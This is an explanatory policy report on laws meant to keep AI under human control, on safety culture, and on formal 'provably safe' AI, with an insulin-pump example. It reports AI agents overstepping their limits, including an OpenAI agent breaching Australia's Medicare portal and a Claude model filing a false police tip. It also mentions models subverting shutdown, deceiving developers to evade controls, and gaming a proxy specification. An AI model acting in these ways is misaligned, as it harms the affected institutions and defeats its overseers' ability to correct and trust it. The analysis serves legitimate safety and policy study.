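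People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. If the agency never opened, the bill's pause on advanced development would continue, so the burden of official delay would fall on developers rather than the public.

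The bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements and measures such as export controls. American courts seldom enforce a declaration of policy against a president, so this provision is probably weaker than the "must seek to secure" wording in Sobel's bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support the bill would attract. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

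State Senator Josh Becker introduced California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December with the backing of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It would regulate how developers use computing power and would not ban any kind of system. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would have to publish every month how they divide computing power between serving customers, building new models and safety work, and let independent reviewers verify the figures. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit computing power for building more capable systems, delay a developer's internal use of models that automate AI research, and require developers to set aside a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

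Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the bill as aimed at the five fastest-moving labs, with caps that the office would adjust every quarter. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. A cap on the share of computing power would still let this research grow as a company added chips. A company with 100,000 chips and a 20% cap could use 20,000 of them for the research, or 40,000 if it doubled its chips. The state would have to lower the cap or add an absolute limit to prevent that growth.

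Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, finds that the bill provides for both relative and absolute limits. Mowshowitz endorses it, but admits that a year earlier the danger of clumsy or overly aggressive enforcement would have been a reason not to. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about capping shares.

The Act would give Californians collective control over the pace of development, through an office that answers to their governor. Despite its title, it would not require anyone to keep an off switch or approve an agent's actions. A separate package state senators introduced the same day comes closer to the other senses of control. It would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require plans for emergency shutdowns, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027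 AI safety bills* that the legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January.

#### A treaty and a constitution

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union, already has a treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain and the United States both signed. States that ratify it must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties mostly require states to make an effort rather than guarantee a result. States need only assess whether some uses of AI call for a ban.

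The convention was not written to prevent loss of control, and it leaves large gaps in that area. States do not have to apply it to national security, and it generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. Its members supervise it by meeting and reporting to one another. According to Westminster Brief's record of a House of Lords exchange early in 2026, the minister said the government would legislate "where necessary" but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation. A peer then pointed out that the convention "would set binding duties on the UK".

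A proposal in Greece would add a clause on AI to the constitution. Two successive parliaments must approve such a change, at least one of them by a three-fifths majority, so the clause would be slow to adopt or repeal. Greek judges refuse to apply laws that conflict with the constitution, so the clause would have more force in Greece than any G20 declaration. Judges could more easily refuse to apply a law that gave AI too much control than order parliament to pass a law it had neglected. Greek courts would have no authority over a company training a model in California.

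### The argument for a duty

Supporters of a duty argue roughly that if people lost control of a very capable AI system, the harm would reach everyone, including people who had no say in building it. They say that competing companies cannot prevent this by themselves, and that states have a duty to bind them all because only states can. Critics have disputed every step of this argument.

#### Harm to everyone, and the trouble with definitions

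Pinsent Masons reports that Sobel told the House of Commons a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". Ministers were noncommittal when peers raised similar fears in January. On 26 January, one said that the definition of superintelligence and whether it is achievable were both matters of debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Three days later, in a debate on an international moratorium, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said for the government that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026).

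By the end of November the prime minister was describing a "dangerous tipping point", so the government now relies less on that answer. Uncertainty is in any case a weak objection to a duty of effort, because under the 2007 judgment a state has to act once it learns of a serious risk, even if the harm is not yet certain.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem for a criminal law, which has to tell people in advance what they may not build. Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI that already exists. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models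 "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. If they are right about the models, the bill would make the frontier developers' current products illegal.

This is a fair reading of the words Schlangen quotes, and Sobel's bill has a similar problem. The bill defines superintelligence narrowly, but treats work designed to improve an AI system's ability to break into computers as facilitating superintelligence. A company that trained a model to attack the company's own software, to find flaws before criminals did, might commit a crime. Under the draft, intending to produce benefits is no defence.

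The sponsors answer, in part, that they intend to stop current work. Sanders's Senate office says he wants "to immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI". That aim explains a ban on new models better than a ban on possessing old ones. Casar has also moved towards a narrower bill. In a November interview he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement "until we have better control on the situation", and thought some Republicans might support it. Schlangen replies that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so the new bill would have to be drafted from scratch.

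Legislators can't remove the difficulty with better wording alone. A narrow definition, such as a system able to defeat the army and the police, describes what people fear. But nobody can safely test whether a system meets it, and the clearest proof would be an actual defeat. Warning signs such as hacking ability can be measured now, but ordinary products already show them. Legislators therefore have to choose between a law that may apply too late and one that also covers useful systems.

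#### Why companies might not stop themselves

A company might profit from taking a risk that is bad for the world. Suppose releasing a system early would gain it $5 billion but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the gain. But the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, say $500 billion, so their expected loss is only $0.5 billion and their expected net gain is $4.5 billion.

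Competition makes it worse, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the January debate, said each company felt compelled to move faster because its competitors were. Hunt also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. That offer will have little effect unless someone can get the others to join.

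Baroness Lloyd replied that cooperation already worked. She said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models in close collaboration with developers, who had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. Regulators in each field, such as finance or communications, would deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lord Tarassenko opposed a moratorium, but he pointed out that this testing relied on voluntary agreements and wanted ministers to consider making it compulsory. Testing can also leave a developer's incentives unchanged, because a developer that stands to gain $4.5 billion from a model still has a reason to release it after the institute has said it is dangerous.

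#### Rivals who do not join

Only states can make laws for companies, and no single state can regulate them all. Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords that even nuclear weapons had spread to North Korea, although building them takes huge plants that other countries can see. He argued that superintelligent AI would need less infrastructure and be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably win everything. He therefore feared a one-sided moratorium more than Western development. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but not possible in the short term, because the Trump administration would stand in its way, and Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable.

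Supporters answered by citing treaties made in earlier periods of tension. Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and wrongly said that every country signed it within two years. It took effect in that time, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. It is still a useful precedent, since a treaty can begin to work before every country has joined. But its members had substitutes for the banned chemicals, while a government that gave up superintelligence would lose what others might see as a decisive advantage.

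Sobel denies that there is an advantage to give up. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he argues that a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods would endanger the country that built it as much as everyone else. A country would benefit from winning the race Markham describes only if it could control the system it built.

Whether a country has a selfish reason to go ahead depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that, in the worked example, a country rather than the company would gain the $5 billion and bear a quarter of the damage. At a risk of one in a thousand, its expected loss is $2.5 billion, so it has a selfish reason to go ahead. At one in a hundred, the expected loss is $25 billion, so it has a selfish reason to stop, whatever its rivals do. If governments came to believe the higher figure, an agreement would be much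 easier to reach, and a duty to study the risk and share the results could help bring that about.

Markham's claim that development is easy to hide is also questionable, because training a frontier model currently takes enormous data centres. Sobel's draft relies on this in requiring major suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers. The register would work less well if developers learned to build dangerous systems with far less computing power. Sobel concedes that the bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement" but says it would at least force the government to confront the threat.

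#### Power in the hands of the state

Lord Strasburger warned the House of Lords that a small group could use superintelligence to concentrate economic and political power, and that a state or corporation could use it to keep a repressive regime in power for generations. He wanted a moratorium, but a government strong enough to enforce one could also inspect every laboratory, switch off its critics' systems and perhaps keep the best models for itself.

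Sanders answers that the power is already concentrated, and his Senate office says the future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". That is a good reason to take the decision away from the companies, but it does not show that a government department can be trusted with it.

Sobel's draft bill binds the Crown, so its bans would also stop British government departments from building the prohibited systems. The home secretary would have to give Parliament written reasons for renewing an emergency direction, but not for issuing the first one. The California bill's requirement to make findings and consider milder options would give a company something to challenge in court.

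## What legislators mean by a culture of safety

Even with powerful inspectors, a government will learn of most dangers only if people inside the companies notice and report them. At OpenAI, what one team saw in May 2026 had not reached the leaders who needed to know it in July. Nuclear engineers would call that a weakness of safety culture, which is an organisation's habit of putting safety first, reporting errors and acting on warnings.

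### The term after Chernobyl

Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl that April. In 1983, engineers testing a reactor of the same design in Lithuania had found that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers knew this, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was when they pressed the emergency button.

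In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the same advisory group defined the term as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, as an overriding priority, safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". Because nobody can inspect attitudes directly, the group looked for conduct that would reveal them.

Before any task that affects safety, workers with a questioning attitude ask what could go wrong and whether anything is unusual. They also report their own mistakes, which they will do only if managers treat most errors as something to learn from. The group reserved discipline for gross negligence and repeated failings, and warned against punishing people in ways that lead them to hide errors. A follow-up, the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002), estimates that there are at least ten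 near misses for every event with real consequences, so if a plant's staff report hardly any, they are probably withholding reports.

Staff also need the authority to stop work. The IAEA group wanted managers to praise people who stop a job over a reasonable doubt about safety, even when production suffers. Leaders have to act on what they hear, because employees notice when a manager who talks about safety lets a shortcut pass.

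### How culture differs from compliance and proof

Compliance means following the rules. The IAEA group describes it as an early stage that an organisation must go through and maintain, but says good practices "are not sufficient if applied mechanically". Suppose an AI company requires two engineers to approve a test environment before agents enter it. If both sign after a glance, they have complied. An engineer with a questioning attitude would ask what happens if the environment's barrier has an undiscovered flaw, as one did in July.

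A company with a safety proof still needs a good culture, because somebody has to notice when one of the proof's assumptions fails. But culture cannot replace the proof, because a company full of candid, careful people could still build a system that nobody yet knows how to control. The evaluation group METR agreed in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because of what the models could not do.

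### What legislators have asked for

The most direct appeal from legislators to the companies came on 3 September, when five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California published a letter, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They never used the word "culture", but they wanted the companies to show "the seriousness of purpose that this moment demands" and to stop racing ahead of their own safety research. This seems close to what the nuclear experts had in mind, that a company should be willing to lose time and money when it has a doubt about safety.

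The lawmakers asked for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". The companies would work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace at which they were making models more capable. New details of the Hugging Face break-in prompted the letter, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Senator Scott Wiener's office. OpenAI was also unveiling GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical.

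A pact could remove one of the pressures that weaken a culture of safety, though it would not create that culture by itself. A company that halts a training run at its safety team's request falls behind unless its competitors halt too. However, the letter leaves the companies to decide how to compare progress in safety with progress in capability, who would verify compliance, and how to penalize cheating. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break US antitrust law, and state legislators cannot exempt them from it.

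OpenAI said in September that it would work with other developers on voluntary standards. It also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that means slower progress in capabilities. These statements do not commit OpenAI to a particular pace.

Members of Congress have been less willing to leave the matter to the companies. According to CFO Dive, Representative Lori Trahan wrote after Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system." She is a sponsor of a bill that would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Senator Raphael Warnock (2026) wrote of the companies, "We cannot rely on them to regulate themselves." According to Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, top Democrats called for new restrictions after Axios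 reported on safety alarms inside the companies in November.

Bores, who led the September letter, doesn't rely on goodwill either. The letter describes the pact as an addition to government action. Less than two weeks later, Bores signed the appeal to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, which asked for mandatory independent audits and said that companies could not be trusted to set the rules.

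### What the laws require

California's SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, instead requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its author, Wiener, thinks it would make a good national standard, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports.

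New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared the three while SB 315, since enacted, was awaiting the governor's signature.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are, roughly, frontier models that could do serious damage across the EU. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

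| | Safety framework | Incident reports | Whistleblowers | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | large developers publish one and keep it up to date | within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | no retaliation; notice of rights; anonymous internal channel | none |
| New York, RAISE Act | much the same | within 72 hours | general state labour law | none |
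| Illinois, SB 315 | much the same | within 72 hours | as in California | required for large developers |
| EU AI Act and code | developers adopt one and notify the EU's AI Office | the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | general EU whistleblower law; the code lists non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture | the code expects outside evaluators, or a justification for doing without |

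Under the state laws, a developer largely writes the standard by which others will judge it. A developer could publish a vague framework, follow it and stay within the law. Illinois's auditors are meant to make this harder. But Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, describes their job in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* as verifying key disclosures, which is narrower than deciding whether the company's precautions are good enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a draft federal bill would have auditors judge the precautions too. Lehane supports audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but warns states against adding much more because he believes a patchwork of rules would divert money from safety work.

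The state laws may also miss some of the most capable models, because they define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations. A company that has trained one model above the threshold still needs a framework, but it might not have to publish reports on its new models below the threshold.

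Companies that sign Europe's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers act on. These are only examples, so a company could ignore the survey and still argue that its culture was healthy. One way to meet a related commitment is to appoint a senior executive who monitors risk and has no responsibility for research or products.

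The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

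### The notion applied to 2026

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI has since become more open about such events. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Publishing these cases is what a learning organisation does, but it came too late to help the Australian government check its systems between June and September.

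Anthropic had a similar delay. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so the harm was probably slight, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was a disruptive precaution to take over near misses, and it reflects better on the company's safety culture than the delay does.

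The state laws would probably not have made either company report sooner. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that a critical safety incident under these laws generally involves actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, so a false tip in a spam folder would not count. Companies would normally report even a qualifying incident to a state office, which may not tell the victim. The European code does cover serious cyberattacks, with a deadline of five days, but the five days begin only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that doesn't look at its logs for two months has not missed the deadline.

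The nuclear experts would have wanted the near misses most, because there are many more of them to learn from. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* partly addresses this by treating a near miss as a possible reason to update a model's risk report. The draft federal bill would drop the requirement of actual harm, but it would also drop the category of models that deceive their developers.

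The evidence about OpenAI's culture from inside the company is harder to weigh. David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, quit by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson was well placed to see whether warnings made it into the reports and what happened next, but this is one former employee's judgement. The company's answer is equally hard to check, and in 1991 the IAEA group expected almost every organisation to say "But this is what we do already" in response to a description of good safety culture.

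An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence than either statement, particularly if the company had to publish the results every year. It would also show whether the people who raise concerns still work there. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Departures like Robinson's can alert the public, but they also leave fewer people inside to ask awkward questions.

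Anthropic gave the clearest example of stopping work. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research.

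Anthropic's training delay matches what the nuclear experts recommended, which was to stop because of a doubt, before anything has gone wrong. Still, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and rivals have not promised to wait. Anthropic's leaders made the decision, so it doesn't show outsiders whether a junior engineer there could halt a run, or how doing so would affect that engineer's career. Anthropic could also change its mind, whereas the legislators' pact would involve several companies and an outside verifier.

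### Whether a law can create a culture

The IAEA group wrote in 2002 that safety culture "cannot be directly regulated". Aviation has tested how much a law can do indirectly.

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within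 ten days and there was no accident or crime. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in more than a million reports.

In 2001, Denmark's parliament made safety reporting compulsory for aviation staff, but also confidential and largely free of punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg recounts in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). Controllers presumably hadn't become that much more careless, so the increase shows that a law can quickly make people more willing to report, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

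Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a regulated company can have safety procedures without a safety culture. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software relying on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees. Two years before the first crash, Boeing already had the kind of employee survey that Europe's AI code recommends. In that 2016 survey of employees who did certification work, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

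In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, also tried to stop work. He urged the head of the 737 programme to halt the production line because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but Boeing kept it running. Pierson was worried about assembly quality, not the software that caused the crashes, but the refusal shows how the company weighed a warning against its schedule.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened oversight of delegated work, called for formal safety management systems at manufacturers and ordered an expert review of Boeing. The reviewers reported in February 2024, a month after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. They found that senior managers and other employees understood safety culture differently, and that employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had drawn up the required procedures by then, but many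 of the employees meant to use them did not trust them.

The Danish law was more effective in this respect because it changed what happened to a person who spoke up. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections do something similar, but neither state has an equivalent of NASA to gather near misses from every developer and pass on the lessons without penalising whoever reported them. Fines of $1 million or more per violation may deter concealment, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to read "incident" narrowly. The IAEA group warned regulators that a company will seem to have more failures when it improves its reporting, and that a harsh reaction may stop the improvement.

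Errors by AI systems can also go unnoticed for longer than most airline errors. A pilot who descends too low usually finds out within minutes, but Anthropic's staff took weeks to discover what their model had sent to the Philadelphia police. Immunity for honest reports doesn't help if no one has noticed the error. A reporting law for AI would therefore also have to require companies to look for errors, for example by reviewing the logs of any agent with internet access within a fixed number of days.

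## What "provably safe" can mean

Reviewing logs finds errors only after an AI system has made them. Some researchers and campaigners want proof of safety before anyone releases or even builds the most capable systems, but they mean different things by "proof".

In a December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology physicist Max Tegmark rejected proof "in the weak sense of persuading some judge" and asked for proof in the sense of "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". By the end of the talk, the demand was milder. Tegmark wanted to outlaw artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, if it lacks "quantitative safety bounds", and compared this with the ban on selling drugs without figures for their side effects. But a drug company persuades a regulator that side effects are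 rare enough, rather than proving them impossible, so the comparison relies on the weak sense of proof that Tegmark had rejected.

An open letter of October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence, relies on agreement among scientists instead. That makes four standards:

| Standard | What someone has to establish | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | the harm cannot happen if the stated assumptions are true | a proof checker |
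| Proved bound | the probability of harm is below a stated figure if the assumptions are true | a proof checker, once people have chosen the figure |
| Legal proof | the argument and evidence are good enough to allow use | a regulator or court |
| Expert agreement | most people who understand the subject think it is safe | the experts |

Even for a small medical device, "provably safe" can mean very different things. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose), so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. Suppose a company trains a neural network to choose the doses based on glucose readings, which a sensor under the skin takes every five minutes.

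### Proving that an overdose cannot happen

A proof needs a precise harmful event. Call it *H*: after a dose that the system chose, the patient's glucose falls below 2 millimoles per litre, less than half the normal level. It also needs a model of the patient and the sensor, which here consists of three assumptions:

- each unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 3 in total;
- everything else that lowers glucose, such as exercise, takes off at most 1 over any period;
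- the sensor never reads more than 0.5 too high.

The engineers don't have to understand the neural network, because they put a simple checking program between it and the pump. When the network proposes a dose, the checker adds the insulin still active from earlier doses to get a total of *u* units. It lets the dose through only if the sensor reading is at least 3.5 + 3*u*. At a reading of 11, the total can be at most 2.5 units.

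Whenever a dose goes through, the true glucose level is at least the reading minus 0.5, so it is at least 3 + 3*u*. The insulin lowers it by at most 3*u* and everything else by at most 1, which leaves at least 2. The same argument applies to each later dose, so *H* never happens, whatever the network proposes.

This proof is valid, but no doctor should rely on it, because real patients have no fixed ceiling of 3 per unit. Illness, alcohol and exercise change how strongly insulin works. The engineers could assume a ceiling of 30 to be safe, but then the checker would allow only a quarter of a unit at a reading of 11, far too little for most adults.

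### Proving a bound on the probability

The engineers can instead accept that the assumptions sometimes fail and limit how often. Given a world model *W*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, they try to prove that

P(*H* within time *T*) ≤ ε,

where P is the probability according to *W*, and ε (the Greek letter epsilon) is the highest risk that people will accept. Let *T* be one year and ε one in a million.

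The earlier proof shows that *H* can happen only if at least one of the three assumptions fails. Suppose that, according to *W*, the chance of a failure during a year is 5 in ten million for the insulin assumption, 1 in ten million for exercise and the like, and 3 in ten million for the sensor. The chance that at least one fails, and therefore the chance of *H*, cannot exceed the sum, 9 in ten million, which is below the limit. This bound holds even if the failures are connected, for instance because illness affects both the patient and the sensor.

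If ten million patients use the system, the bound of one in a million per patient-year allows an average of 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 overdoses a year. At that rate, if overdoses were independent, a year without any would come about once in 22,000 years. To get the chance of any overdose in a given year down to 1%, the company would have to prove a bound of one in a billion.

The bound also allows a much worse outcome, in which all ten million patients are harmed at once. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that a faulty software update causes every pump to overdose its patient. Each patient's risk is still one in a million, and the average is still ten victims a year. A limit on the risk to each person therefore does not distinguish this disaster from separate accidents. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions the societal risk curve,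 which does so by setting a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Legislators who fear a catastrophe would need a limit of that kind.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The 17 authors of that paper include Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Sanjit Seshia, whose earlier work described verification in terms of a system, an environment and a property. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in dangerous systems, since testers may miss a serious failure. Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, is a research programme that seeks a quantified safety guarantee from three components:

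- a *world model*, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which establishes how far the AI meets the specification according to the world model, ideally with a proof that outsiders can check.

The world model lets engineers state requirements about outcomes, such as "glucose never falls below 2." Proving this requires a model of the patient, whereas "the pump never delivers more than five units an hour" concerns only the pump.

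Dalrymple and colleagues add two conditions. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and overestimate the danger where it cannot be exact. The specification should also express society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Even if a mathematician can prove that the risk is below one in a million, patients and the public should have a say in whether that is low enough.

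In the formal version, π is the AI's policy, its rule for choosing each action based on everything it has observed and done so far, and *m* is the world model. The specification ψ assigns each pair a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range. For the insulin system, ψ(π, *m*) could be the probability of *H* within a year. The verifier would output a range of 0 to 0.0000009, which lies within the permitted range of 0 to 0.000001.

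The world model may give a set of probability distributions for what happens next, rather than a single one, because some uncertainty has no well-founded probability. Engineers can estimate from data how often a sensor fails, but they may have no sound basis for putting a probability on a patient taking a dose and then skipping lunch. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty. The model can list the possible behaviours without probabilities, and the verifier then has to check the specification for every one of them.

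The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | none | no quantified guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | human judges' intuitions | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | a learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models by people | ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | a standard set of tests |
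| 3 | cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | formal logic in which neural networks define some of the concepts | an automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all of which people have audited | the same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
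| 6 | | hand-written, for comprehensive properties that are hard to formalise | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

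Dalrymple and colleagues say that only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. The usual methods for assessing frontier models, standard tests and attempts by people to provoke bad behaviour, belong near the bottom of that scale.

The insulin checker is at level 10 on the verifier scale because its proof fits into a few sentences. The patient model would be at level 3 if diabetes specialists had audited it, and so would the specification, which covers one limited property. The high verifier score cannot make up for the lower ones, because even a perfect proof about an inaccurate model of the patient does not guarantee the real patient's safety.

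General-purpose systems are harder mainly because of the other two scales. The paper's example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would have to describe a large part of human life. The specification would also have to define harm, and people disagree about borderline cases.

### What the guarantee leaves out

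*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes, in discussing software, that a proof can show that a system meets its specification but not that the specification fits the real world. In the insulin example, a patient could be harmed in at least three ways even though every line of the proof is correct.

The model of the patient may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. A pump that makes a decision every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If δ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability for a year is only about 0.90. Most patients in the remaining 10% would probably be fine, since a wrong model need not lead to an overdose, but the proof gives no assurance about them. To keep the total risk from model errors below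 one in a million a year, δ would have to be about one in 100 billion, which no clinical trial could establish.

The sensor may also fail in a way the engineers did not foresee. Paracetamol, the common painkiller, makes some glucose sensors read too high. Suppose it adds 4 to the reading of a patient whose true level is 7. The checker receives a reading of 11 and allows 2.5 units of insulin, which can lower glucose by 7.5, more than the patient's true level.

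A specification can also leave out harms. *H* covers only low glucose, so a pump that never delivers insulin meets the specification, and its patients die of untreated diabetes. The engineers would surely add an upper limit for glucose, but if training rewards the network for a low average, it may learn to keep patients at 2.1, which is dangerous yet allowed by the specification. The paper warns that a measurable stand-in for harm may work well in ordinary use and fail once a capable system optimises for it.

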